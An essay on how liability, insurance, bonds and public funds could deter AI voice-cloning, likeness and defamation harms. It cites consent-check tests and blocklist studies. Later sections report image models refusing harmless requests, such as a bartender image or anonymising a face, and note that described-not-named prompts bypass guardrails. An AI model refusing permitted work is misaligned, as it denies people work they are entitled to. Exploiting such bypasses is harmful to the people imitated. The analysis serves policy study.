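The firm in Shavell's model risks one accident, while a voice service harms many people a little, so a precaution that prevents only some of the harm can be worthless to the service's owners. If a $300,000 filter stopped half the imitations and 5% of the remaining victims still won their claims, the service would owe $2 million instead of $4 million. Either amount would bankrupt it, so the filter would save the owners nothing.

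If the 50 winners share the company's $1.5 million, each gets $30,000 for a $4,000 loss. If all 1,000 victims claimed, each would get $1,500. If the award were a fixed $25,000, the company could pay all 50 winners and have $250,000 left. The company's lack of money matters only once the law does something about the victims who never sue.

### Who cannot pay, and who can

| Defendant | What stops the victim collecting | Effect of a larger award |
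|---|---|---|
| Anonymous user | Nobody knows whom to sue | None |
| Foreign scammer | Hidden money, and a court abroad that may not help | None |
| Small clone app | It owns too little | Some, until the award reaches everything it owns |
| Shell company | The owners keep the money elsewhere | Little, unless a court can reach the owners |
| Large AI company | Almost nothing, for claims of this size | A great deal |

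Much of the literature on AI and insolvency concerns the last row, because it deals with disasters that would cost more than any company is worth. Likeness and defamation claims are far smaller. Wolf River Electric's highest estimate of its damages, $210 million, is less than Google's parent company makes in profit in a day. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites press reports that OpenAI has insurance of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, and notes that Anthropic is paying a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. Plaintiffs suing companies like these have more trouble proving their claims than collecting damages.

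### Making someone solvent responsible

Shavell's remedies include making one party liable for another's wrongs. This works if the liable party has money and can see and influence what the other does. A small clone app often runs on a larger company's voice model and pays for it by use. If that supplier had to pay the damages the app could not, it would want consent checks on every app it served. It could also build them more cheaply than each app could, since a $1.2 million safeguard that serves 100 apps costs $12,000 per app.

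Making the supplier pay would achieve little with open-weight models, because their developers cannot see what users do. The NO FAKES bill's safe harbour would rule out making suppliers of general tools pay.

When the scammer is abroad, the party that can pay is often a bank. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse consumers and very small businesses who are tricked into sending money, normally up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving firms each paying half. This gives both firms a reason to question an odd transfer, regardless of whose voice seemed to request it. The rule does not cover the person imitated, or a large company such as the engineering firm Arup, which lost $25 million to fraudsters using a deepfake of its executives.

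When the defendant is a shell company, usually only its owner has the money to pay. Courts make owners pay their company's debts only in fairly extreme cases, such as when the owners treated its bank account as their own. Plaintiffs have a better chance of recovering money that the owners took out to keep it from creditors, and most US states allow about four years for that. Owners who expect to repay the $1 million have much less reason to leave the company without money.

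### Founders and directors

A director who personally took part in a wrong can often be sued alongside the company, as LeBron James has sued PlayVision's founders. English law protects directors more. In 2024 the UK Supreme Court held that directors share liability for their company's trade mark infringement only if they knew the facts that made it wrongful, and that they need not hand over profits that only the company made.

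Making a founder with $200,000 in savings personally liable adds little to what the 50 winners collect. But the founder decides whether to buy the filter, and most people fear losing their savings more than investors fear losing one start-up among many. In the United States, a debt for a wilful and malicious injury survives personal bankruptcy, so a user who can be identified has the same reason to hesitate.

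Directors usually expect their company's insurance to protect them. According to the law firm Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, several insurers now put "absolute" AI exclusions into directors' policies, which purport to bar claims arising from any use or development of AI. A founder who learns of this will probably be more careful, but a claimant who wins can collect only from the founder's savings.

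### Contracts with model suppliers

Suppliers could use their contracts to require apps to keep proof of consent, carry insurance and accept disconnection after a credible complaint. At present, the contracts mainly pass the cost on to customers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees paid over the previous twelve months, as CSIS describes, and other suppliers offer similar terms. These suppliers promise to cover customers against intellectual property claims, but not defamation claims. A company that pays $50,000 a year for a model and loses a $1 million libel case over its output could normally recover at most $50,000 from the supplier.

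These limits do not bind the victim, who never agreed to them and can still sue the supplier if the law allows it. But they leave the customer with most of the incentive to take care. A large retailer will respond to that incentive, but a clone app that is already nearly worthless has little reason to. Suppliers will insist on stricter terms only if they expect to pay for the app's wrongs.

### Bonds and compulsory insurance

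Legislators can also require money up front. California makes talent agencies post a $50,000 bond that can be used to pay people they cheat, and it could require the same of companies that sell voice clones. In the example, a $750,000 bond paid by the owners from outside the company would raise what they could lose to $2.25 million, just above the cost of prevention. A bond paid out of the company's existing $1.5 million would not increase their potential loss, though it would stop the owners from withdrawing the money. Neither bond would matter if the awards came to only $1.25 million.

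A bond also keeps out people who should be allowed in. For example, a student who builds a careful tool for people losing their voices may not have $750,000. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, shows that the best minimum asset requirement is lower than the full harm for this reason.

Compulsory insurance requires less money at the start. In one of Shavell's examples, a person with $100,000 has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, that person expects to pay $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000, which is closer to the $10,000 of expected harm. Cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point saves the uninsured person $100 on average. It saves the insured person $500 if the insurer notices and lowers the premium. If the insurer can't tell careful customers from careless ones, compulsory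 cover weakens the incentive to take care, because customers have less to lose and careful ones don't get a lower premium.

Compulsory insurance could solve the problem in the example, but only together with larger awards. If each of the 50 winners received $4,000, an insurer would expect to pay $200,000 and would charge the service roughly that much. The service would pay the premium and carry on. If each winner received $80,000, the insurer would have to charge about $4 million, so the owners would buy the safeguards or close. Weil and Arnold (2025), commenting on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue more generally that insurance probably won't make AI companies pay for the harm they cause unless the law makes them liable first.

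The larger awards might not be insurable, either. California and New York do not let companies insure against punitive damages, and California also bars insurance for wilful acts. The service's insurance could therefore cover careless imitations but not deliberate ones.

### What insurers cover at the end of 2026

Most American businesses buy commercial general liability insurance. One part of the standard policy, known as Coverage B, pays for "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel and some violations of privacy. A lawyer can often fit a cloned voice in an advertisement under that heading, and the insurer then normally pays for the defence too. The Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), an optional standard clause, removes this cover for any injury "arising out of" generative AI. A broader clause also removes cover for bodily injury and property damage. Insurers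 have been able to use both since January 2026, according to Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*

By April 2026, state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage, according to the technology news site The Information, cited by CSIS. Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors, counted 4,078 filings of generative AI exclusions by the end of July, of which 2,369 were in force (Rosanes, 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). A filing allows an insurer to use the exclusion but doesn't require it to. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to use its own.

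Some insurance exclusions are very broad. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed one for "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant could lose its coverage because a claimant merely suspected that a voice was synthetic. Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* that John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" if broad exclusions spread.

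These changes matter less to deliberate imitators, because Coverage B already excluded knowing violations of another person's rights. It also excluded libel and advertising claims against companies in the business of publishing or internet search. The loss of coverage mainly affects businesses like a shop that buys an AI voice for a radio advertisement without knowing that the voice copies a real presenter. The shop will have to pay its own lawyer and may not be able to pay the presenter as well. However, an uninsured shop that knows about the exclusion has a reason to ask where the voice came from. Its old policy gave it none, because the premium did not depend on how the shop used AI.

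No insurer offers a replacement on terms approved by state regulators, Rosanes reports. CSIS describes a small specialist market instead:

- Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco firm, writes up to $50 million of cover per customer. Its customers include ElevenLabs, which sells synthetic voices.
- Armilla AI covers losses from invented or inaccurate output, up to $25 million.
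- The People's Insurance Company of China has piloted a policy for claims that AI content infringed someone's portrait, reputation or intellectual property. Of the three, it is the closest match to the wrongs in question.

A limit of $25 million is low for a large AI company facing a catastrophe, but it would cover the awards to the 50 winners in the example six times over. For these claims, the harder question is whether a small clone app would buy a policy at all. Shavell's argument suggests it wouldn't, because a firm with $30,000 that insures against a $100,000 liability spends 70% of its premium covering damages it couldn't have paid anyway.

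### Whether insurers would make firms careful

In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz, an insurance law professor, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, doubt that insurers would improve AI safety. They base this on cyber insurance, which American officials once hoped would push companies towards better security. Insurers sent out long questionnaires but rarely checked the answers. A company could truthfully report using two-step logins even if some old accounts had none. Most insurers ended up setting prices by revenue and industry, so better security earned no discount. Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same with AI, because loss data are scarce and soon out of date, and few insurers have the expertise to judge a model.

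How well the comparison fits depends on the wrong. An insurer can check in a day whether a company that sells 200 stock voices has 200 signed consents, much as a fire insurer checks for sprinklers. Insuring a service that clones whatever customers upload is more like insuring against cyberattacks, since fraudsters will look for ways around each new check. For false statements, an insurer could test a chatbot on a few thousand names, but the result might not hold after the next update. Insurers could also face many claims at once. If an update to a widely used model made it invent criminal records, every company whose chatbot ran on it could face claims in the same week.

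Law professors Catherine Sharkey and Kenneth Abraham are more optimistic about the supply of insurance. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, they call the worries about insuring AI liability exaggerated or unwarranted, and expect special AI policies to grow the way cyber insurance grew into a $16.5 billion business in the United States. They could be right about growth and Schwarcz and Wolff right about safety, in which case insurance would give victims someone to collect from without making firms more careful.

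In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (December 2025), Trout asks when insurers reduce harm even though they make their customers less afraid of it. Trout works for AIUC, which has an interest in the answer but did not fund the research. The article finds insurance most promising for catastrophes that hurt outsiders, and much less so for small risks and for products that hurt their own buyers, because the market already punishes carelessness there. Trout would require a few leading AI developers to insure against catastrophes only, ideally through one specialised insurer that they own together. A developer could not meet the requirement by insuring itself through a subsidiary.

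Such a rule would not help Ashley MacIsaac, or anyone copied by a small app. Trout's reason for expecting little from insurance against small risks, that customers can leave a product that harms them, also fits these people badly, because someone whose voice a stranger uploads was never a customer. Shavell makes the same distinction between customers and strangers, and thinks requirements to hold assets or insurance make sense mainly for firms that harm strangers.

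Many scholars favour strict liability for AI because victims can seldom prove what went wrong inside a model. Mark Geistfeld, a New York University law professor, objects in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026) that injured people often have health insurance already. If the company must insure the same injury, the public pays a second time through higher prices, and may lose more than it gains in safety.

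The objection about duplicating insurance is strong for physical injuries but weak here, because hardly anyone has a policy that pays when a chatbot calls them a murderer or an advertiser copies their voice. The objection is stronger for the therapy bills of someone shown in a fake nude, and for companies with crime insurance against fraudulent transfers, though CSIS notes that most businesses don't carry this insurance.

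### Rivals and public funds

Another proposal, in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025), is for the other leading AI companies to cover catastrophic damages that one of them can't pay. Each would pay according to its riskiness, which regulators would estimate from measures such as computing power and AI revenue. Friedman bases the idea on the state funds that pay policyholders when an insurer fails. In the cleanest version, the others pay only after the company at fault has run out of money, so that company gains nothing by being reckless. The shared liability also gives the companies a reason to watch one another and share safety tools.

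No likeness or defamation claim so far would exceed what a leading AI company can pay, so the scheme as written would never start. It could be adapted to voice services. In the example, $2.5 million of the $4 million would go unpaid, and 25 rivals would owe $100,000 each. The company at fault would still lose only $1.5 million, so any extra care would have to come from the rivals, who would probably find it hard to inspect hundreds of small apps. Computing power would also be a poor measure of risk, since a voice-cloning app needs very little. Friedman concedes that the scheme loses its deterrent effect if companies are rarely found liable, and in the example only 5% of victims win.

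A public fund is simpler for victims. Some American states set up funds for people hurt by drivers who can't pay. Shavell mentions New Jersey's, to which car insurers contribute. If every contributor pays the same, the fund gives nobody a reason to take care. For AI catastrophes, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) suggests compulsory fees that rise with the risk. The government would estimate that risk by surveying experts and rewarding honest answers.

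A fund for cloned voices could set its fees more easily, because an auditor can count the voices for which a service has no verified consent. But anonymous uploaders and foreign scammers would pay nothing, so the services that agreed to an audit would pay for the harm these people cause.

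## Checking whether the threat of payment changes what firms do

Anyone can test whether a voice-cloning service checks for consent by signing up and trying to clone someone else's voice. Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, tried this on six services using publicly available audio of a colleague, and published the results in March 2025. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo cloned the voice after the researchers ticked a box saying they had the legal right to it, or made a similar statement. Descript and Resemble AI required customers to speak a particular phrase first. Justin Brookman, the organisation's technology policy director, described the test to a Senate subcommittee in his *Statement of Justin Brookman* (2025).

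### Proof of consent

The spoken phrase is a cheap check, but it is not secure. According to IT Brew (2025), Consumer Reports noted that customers could easily get round Descript's version. A fraudster could presumably use a clone from one of the other four services to read the phrase aloud. Four of the six companies also opened accounts for anyone who gave a name, an email address or both. Brookman recommends taking credit card details as well, which would help a victim find an anonymous user.

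Two of the four lax companies had already been sued by the time of the test. The actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage sued Lovo in May 2024, and two audiobook narrators sued ElevenLabs that August. Neither suit had led to a consent check on uploads. But both suits concerned voices in the companies' own libraries, and no judge had yet let the Lovo case proceed, so the companies had little reason to expect to have to pay for what their customers uploaded.

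Firms' checks for consent are still uneven. *Alania-2* (2026), a November report by the makers of a Turkish speech system, describes two kinds of clone. For a "professional" clone, the speaker must read a text live, and software compares the reading with the uploaded recordings. For an instant clone, the customer only has to state that the speaker agreed. The company has already paid to build the better check. The main drawback of using it for every clone would be losing customers who want a voice within seconds, most of whom probably have permission. *HeyGen Voice* (2026) says that the video company HeyGen requires verified consent from the person cloned, who can have the voice removed at any time. This is the company's own account, and no outsider appears to have tested it.

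### Blocked names and matched faces

Sony AI researchers Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test of blocks on images of real people. For *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, they sent 1,809 prompts to 14 image models in March 2026, asking for celebrities, fictional characters and company logos, sometimes by name and sometimes only by description. A second model then judged whether each picture showed anything recognisable.

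| Finding | Result |
|---|---|
| Refusals by the three open-weight models | None |
| Refusals by Stability AI's paid models | About 1% each |
| Refusals by Amazon's Titan Image G2 | About 50% |
| Refusals of named prompts by the three strictest models | About 80%, and nearly all if logos don't count |
| Average refusals when the prompt only described the subject | 7% to 8% |

All 14 models faced the same laws, so the gap between 1% and 50% must come largely from what each company chose to do. Blocking names clearly works when a company wants it to. Prompts that describe a person instead of naming them get past the blocks much more often, though a vague description of a celebrity seldom produces a recognisable face. In a sample of 56 attempts to depict the actor Daniel Craig, the models refused seven and produced a likeness in 19.

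These shares are rough. The judging model was right only about 68% of the time on a separate set of labelled images, and Sony owns film and music businesses that want stronger blocks. The test also left out private people, whom no blocklist will include until they ask. Even its "less mainstream" names came from a language model, so those people were famous enough for the model to produce their names.

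Whether a model blocks a request can also depend on how the customer reaches it. According to Biometric Update's *16 major AI image models found vulnerable to synthetic ID generation*, a company that sells detection software got fake identity documents from well-known image tools in 92% of 75 attempts, and found weaker safeguards on developer access than in consumer apps.

Hosts can check uploads for people's faces. In October 2025 YouTube began letting some creators submit identification and a short video of themselves so that its software could search new uploads for their faces. This helps only people who enrol, and it is expensive to build. Google said in 2018 that it had spent more than $100 million on Content ID, its similar system for copyright.

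Voices are harder to match. *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* (2026) examines the limits on tracing a clone to one professional voice actor. Its author found no ready-made matching model suited to these voices and trained on recordings from consenting actors. The study used a public model reportedly trained on millions of clips taken from commercial games without the actors' permission. A victim who relied on that model in court would be using software built in much the same way as the clone.

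### Labels, source checks and corrections

A label may stop viewers from believing an imitation, though it does not prevent one. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, posted 516 AI-made images and videos on five platforms in autumn 2025, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 of them. When it repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 items, LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. The AI tools used to make the items are part of the problem. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, pointed out that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models. Meta's tool, however, did not seem to add the standard hidden data to its images.

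The platforms faced no fine in either test. Toolmakers have faced one since August 2, 2026, when California began requiring AI companies with more than a million monthly users to offer a free public detector for their own output, with a penalty of $5,000 for each day of violation. Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS then examined 13 companies and found no dedicated public detector at seven of them. Only one of the existing detectors recognised every image from its own company's tool. Some of the seven may have needed a few more weeks, or may dispute that the law covers them. Still, a clear duty with a daily penalty had not been enough to make most of the 13 companies ready on time.

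Checking sources before stating facts about a person is harder to test, because the tester has to know the right answer. In 2025 the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union had journalists from 22 broadcasters grade about 3,000 answers that AI assistants gave to questions about the news. The journalists found a significant problem in 45% of the answers and a serious sourcing problem in 31%. Models have improved since then, but access to sources does not prevent every false statement. The false summaries about Wolf River Electric and the Munich publishers came from a Google product that already searched the web and linked to what it found.

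Correction channels are the least documented precaution. The Decoder reported that OpenAI has promised to handle complaints about likenesses quickly. No large AI company appears to publish how many complaints it receives from people its models have misdescribed, or how long it takes to handle those complaints.

### Four changes of course

Firms sometimes tighten their rules after a scandal. The order of events gives some idea of why, but the threat of liability can change what firms do even if no one sues.

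| Product | What happened first | What the firm did | Lawsuit by someone depicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Spring 2023: Brian Hood threatened to sue, and Jonathan Turley complained publicly | By late 2024: replies broke off at certain names | None from either man |
| Sora | October 2025: complaints from families and performers | October 16 and 20: block on Martin Luther King Jr., stronger rules for performers | None known before the changes |
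| Gemma | October 30, 2025: a senator's letter | October 31: withdrawn from a public website | Robby Starbuck sued Google on October 22 |
| Grok | January 2026: public outcry, official investigations, national blocks | January 9 and 14: limits on image editing | Ashley St. Clair sued on January 15 |

OpenAI launched Sora, an app for making and sharing AI videos, on September 30, 2025. Living people were supposed to opt in before they could appear, but this rule didn't protect the dead. Users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a shop and of the late actor Robin Williams, whose daughter asked people to stop sending them to her. OpenAI blocked videos of King after his estate complained, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* (2025). The actor Bryan Cranston told his union that he had appeared in Sora videos without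 opting in. TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails* reported that OpenAI apologised and promised stricter enforcement in a joint statement with the union and talent agencies.

Bad publicity came before any court case. But California gives heirs control over a dead celebrity's likeness for 70 years, so OpenAI's lawyers would have known what a suit might look like. The company also wanted Hollywood's business, and a $1 billion deal with Disney followed. The timing doesn't show how much each of these motives mattered. A critic quoted by Fortune (2025) complained that OpenAI responds to outrage from a very small group and gives everyone else less attention.

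OpenAI's announcement on March 24, 2026 that it would close Sora is weak evidence of deterrence. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) attributed the closure to a shortage of computing power and a decision to concentrate on other products. Field (2026), in *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*, similarly found that Sora had used a lot of computing power without earning enough to justify it.

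xAI's first step, on January 9, was to restrict Grok's image generation to paying subscribers, as Nolan (2026) reported. This made users easier to identify, but it also made the controversial feature a paid one. On January 14 the company said it had stopped Grok's account on X from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis, including for subscribers, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). By then California's attorney general had opened an investigation and several countries had blocked Grok or taken other action, according to LexisNexis' *Musk’s Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026).

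Reuters' *Musk dealt blow over Grok deepfakes, but regulatory fight far from over* (2026) credited regulators with the change, and the dates support that. St. Clair's suit came a day too late to have caused it, although xAI may have expected the suit. A national block also takes users away from a company immediately, while damages may be years away. When Reuters reporters tested Grok in the weeks after the announcement, it still produced sexualised images in response to 45 of their first 55 requests.

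**Gemma.** Senator Marsha Blackburn wrote to Google after Gemma, its open-weight model, invented a sexual assault allegation against her. Within about a day, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people can try its models, and said it had never meant the model to answer consumers' factual questions. Starbuck had been complaining since 2023 and had sued nine days earlier. Blackburn also writes bills that could cost Google money, so the episode suggests that power over future law influences the company more than one pending claim does. But developers could still reach Gemma through Google's programming interface, and copies that people had downloaded still worked.

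A lawsuit threat is the most likely reason ChatGPT blocked certain names, because Hood's lawyers had written to OpenAI and his name was among those blocked. But nobody outside the company knows when the blocks began. The blocked names also included Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor who said he did not know why he was on the list, and "David Mayer", which OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged by mistake. So the blocks can't all have been responses to legal threats.

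No court had ordered payment before any of these changes, or before Grammarly's owner withdrew Expert Review. All these cases involve famous people or large scandals, because reporters rarely notice anything else. The public never hears about features that a company's lawyers cancel before launch for fear of a class action, so news reports probably understate how much liability deters firms. Some evidence points the other way. Columbia Journalism Review observed in autumn 2025 that AI companies were quietly dropping their earlier bans on depicting public figures while voice and likeness suits were increasing.

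### Evidence from comparable fields

The best experiment compares two ways of reporting the same kind of image. In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Li Qiwei and colleagues at the University of Michigan (2024) posted on X 50 AI-made nude images of people who do not exist. They reported 25 as copyright violations and 25 under X's own rule against nude images shared without consent. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within 25 hours, but had removed none of the others after three weeks.

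A site that ignores a valid copyright notice can lose its legal protection and owe heavy damages, while X risked almost nothing by ignoring the other reports. The difference in removals fits this difference in liability very well. The experiment was small and covered one site, and X's copyright team may have been better staffed, though presumably because of the liability. Repeating the test now that the Take It Down Act's 48-hour deadline applies would show whether the new penalties work as well as copyright liability does.

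There is much more data on medicine, and it is less encouraging. A 1991 study of New York hospitals found that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence filed a claim, compared with 5% in the voice-service example. Mello and colleagues (2020) reviewed 37 studies of American malpractice law in JAMA, most of which found no link between a greater risk of liability and better care. By contrast, Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, found that preventable harm in hospitals gradually rose in five states that capped malpractice damages between 2003 and 2005, compared with other states.

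Both results could be right if liability works slowly and through hospitals' routines, because many studies would miss such effects. Doctors are also well insured, and their premiums seldom depend much on their own record. An AI company that pays claims itself may react more strongly than doctors do, though a small voice app with no assets to lose would probably react less.

Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) compared American states before and after they required companies to notify people whose data had leaked, and found that identity theft caused by breaches fell modestly, by about 6%. Some of that drop may have come from customers watching their accounts rather than from better security. Even so, the result supports ordering an AI firm to notify everyone it has imitated, since the notice may do some good even if few of them sue.

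Research on the press deals mostly with what journalists leave out. Dent and Kenyon (2004) compared more than 1,400 newspaper articles from Australia and the United States. Australian publishers usually have to prove that what they print is true, while public figures who sue in the United States must prove actual malice. American papers made damaging allegations more often. Stricter libel law seems to change what papers publish, but the comparison cannot show how many of the allegations Australian papers left out were false.

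### Lawful requests that firms refuse

Copyright notices worked so well on X, but they also remove lawful material. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) studied more than 108 million removal requests, most of them sent to Google's search engine. About 4% named a work that plainly did not match the material targeted, and there was some doubt about the validity of about 28% more. Checking a notice takes staff time, which gives a site another reason to comply.

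Image generators also refuse harmless requests. *VisualErase* (2026) describes a September 2026 test in which a commercial image service refused to alter a photograph of Taylor Swift so that nobody could recognise her. When the request was reworded as removing the identity of a face, the service refused again under its rule on public figures, which was meant to protect her identity.

*IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) tested image models for stereotypes, not likenesses. Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21.2% of the benchmark's requests, including one for a bartender who had just taken an order. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 refused 0.3% of the same kinds of request. Fear of lawsuits probably explains little of that gap, since both companies face similar ones. But a firm that already refuses a fifth of requests in one area might refuse far more if each mistake about a real person could cost it $80,000.

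Automatic detectors would add their own errors. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) found in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* that five leading tools together misclassified genuine images as AI-made 13.33% of the time, and one did so 40% of the time. A host that removed everything such a tool flagged would delete many real photographs.

A more precise check could reduce this problem. In *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026) use an example from music to propose that software compare each request with conditions the rights holder has set, such as allowing educational use but not advertising. With such a check, a singer could permit parodies and refuse endorsements, but somebody would have to record her conditions and users would have to be honest about their purpose.

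### A checklist for judging a remedy

The four questions below work for a statute, a proposed settlement or a court order. The last column applies them to California's detector rule.

| Question | What to find out | California's detector rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Whether the payer has money, and whether an insurer or supplier will bear the cost instead | Large AI companies, to the state or a local government and not to anyone imitated |
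| How likely is payment? | How many victims find out, sue, win and collect, or how often a regulator acts | Only public lawyers can sue, and none appears to have done so yet |
| Is the expected payment more than prevention costs? | The award times the chance of paying, against the cost of the precaution plus the profit it would end | At most about $1.8 million a year, times that chance |
| Can the payer prevent the harm? | Whether it sees the request or the output, and how many lawful uses it would block | It can build the detector, but a detector only identifies an imitation that already exists |

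Suppose a detector costs a company $500,000 (an invented figure) a year to build and maintain. The penalty makes compliance worthwhile only if the company thinks it has more than a 27% chance of having to pay it for the whole year. For a company that thinks the chance is 5%, the expected penalty is about $91,000. California could change that company's mind by raising the daily sum to about $27,400, or by suing one of the seven companies that had no detector in August.
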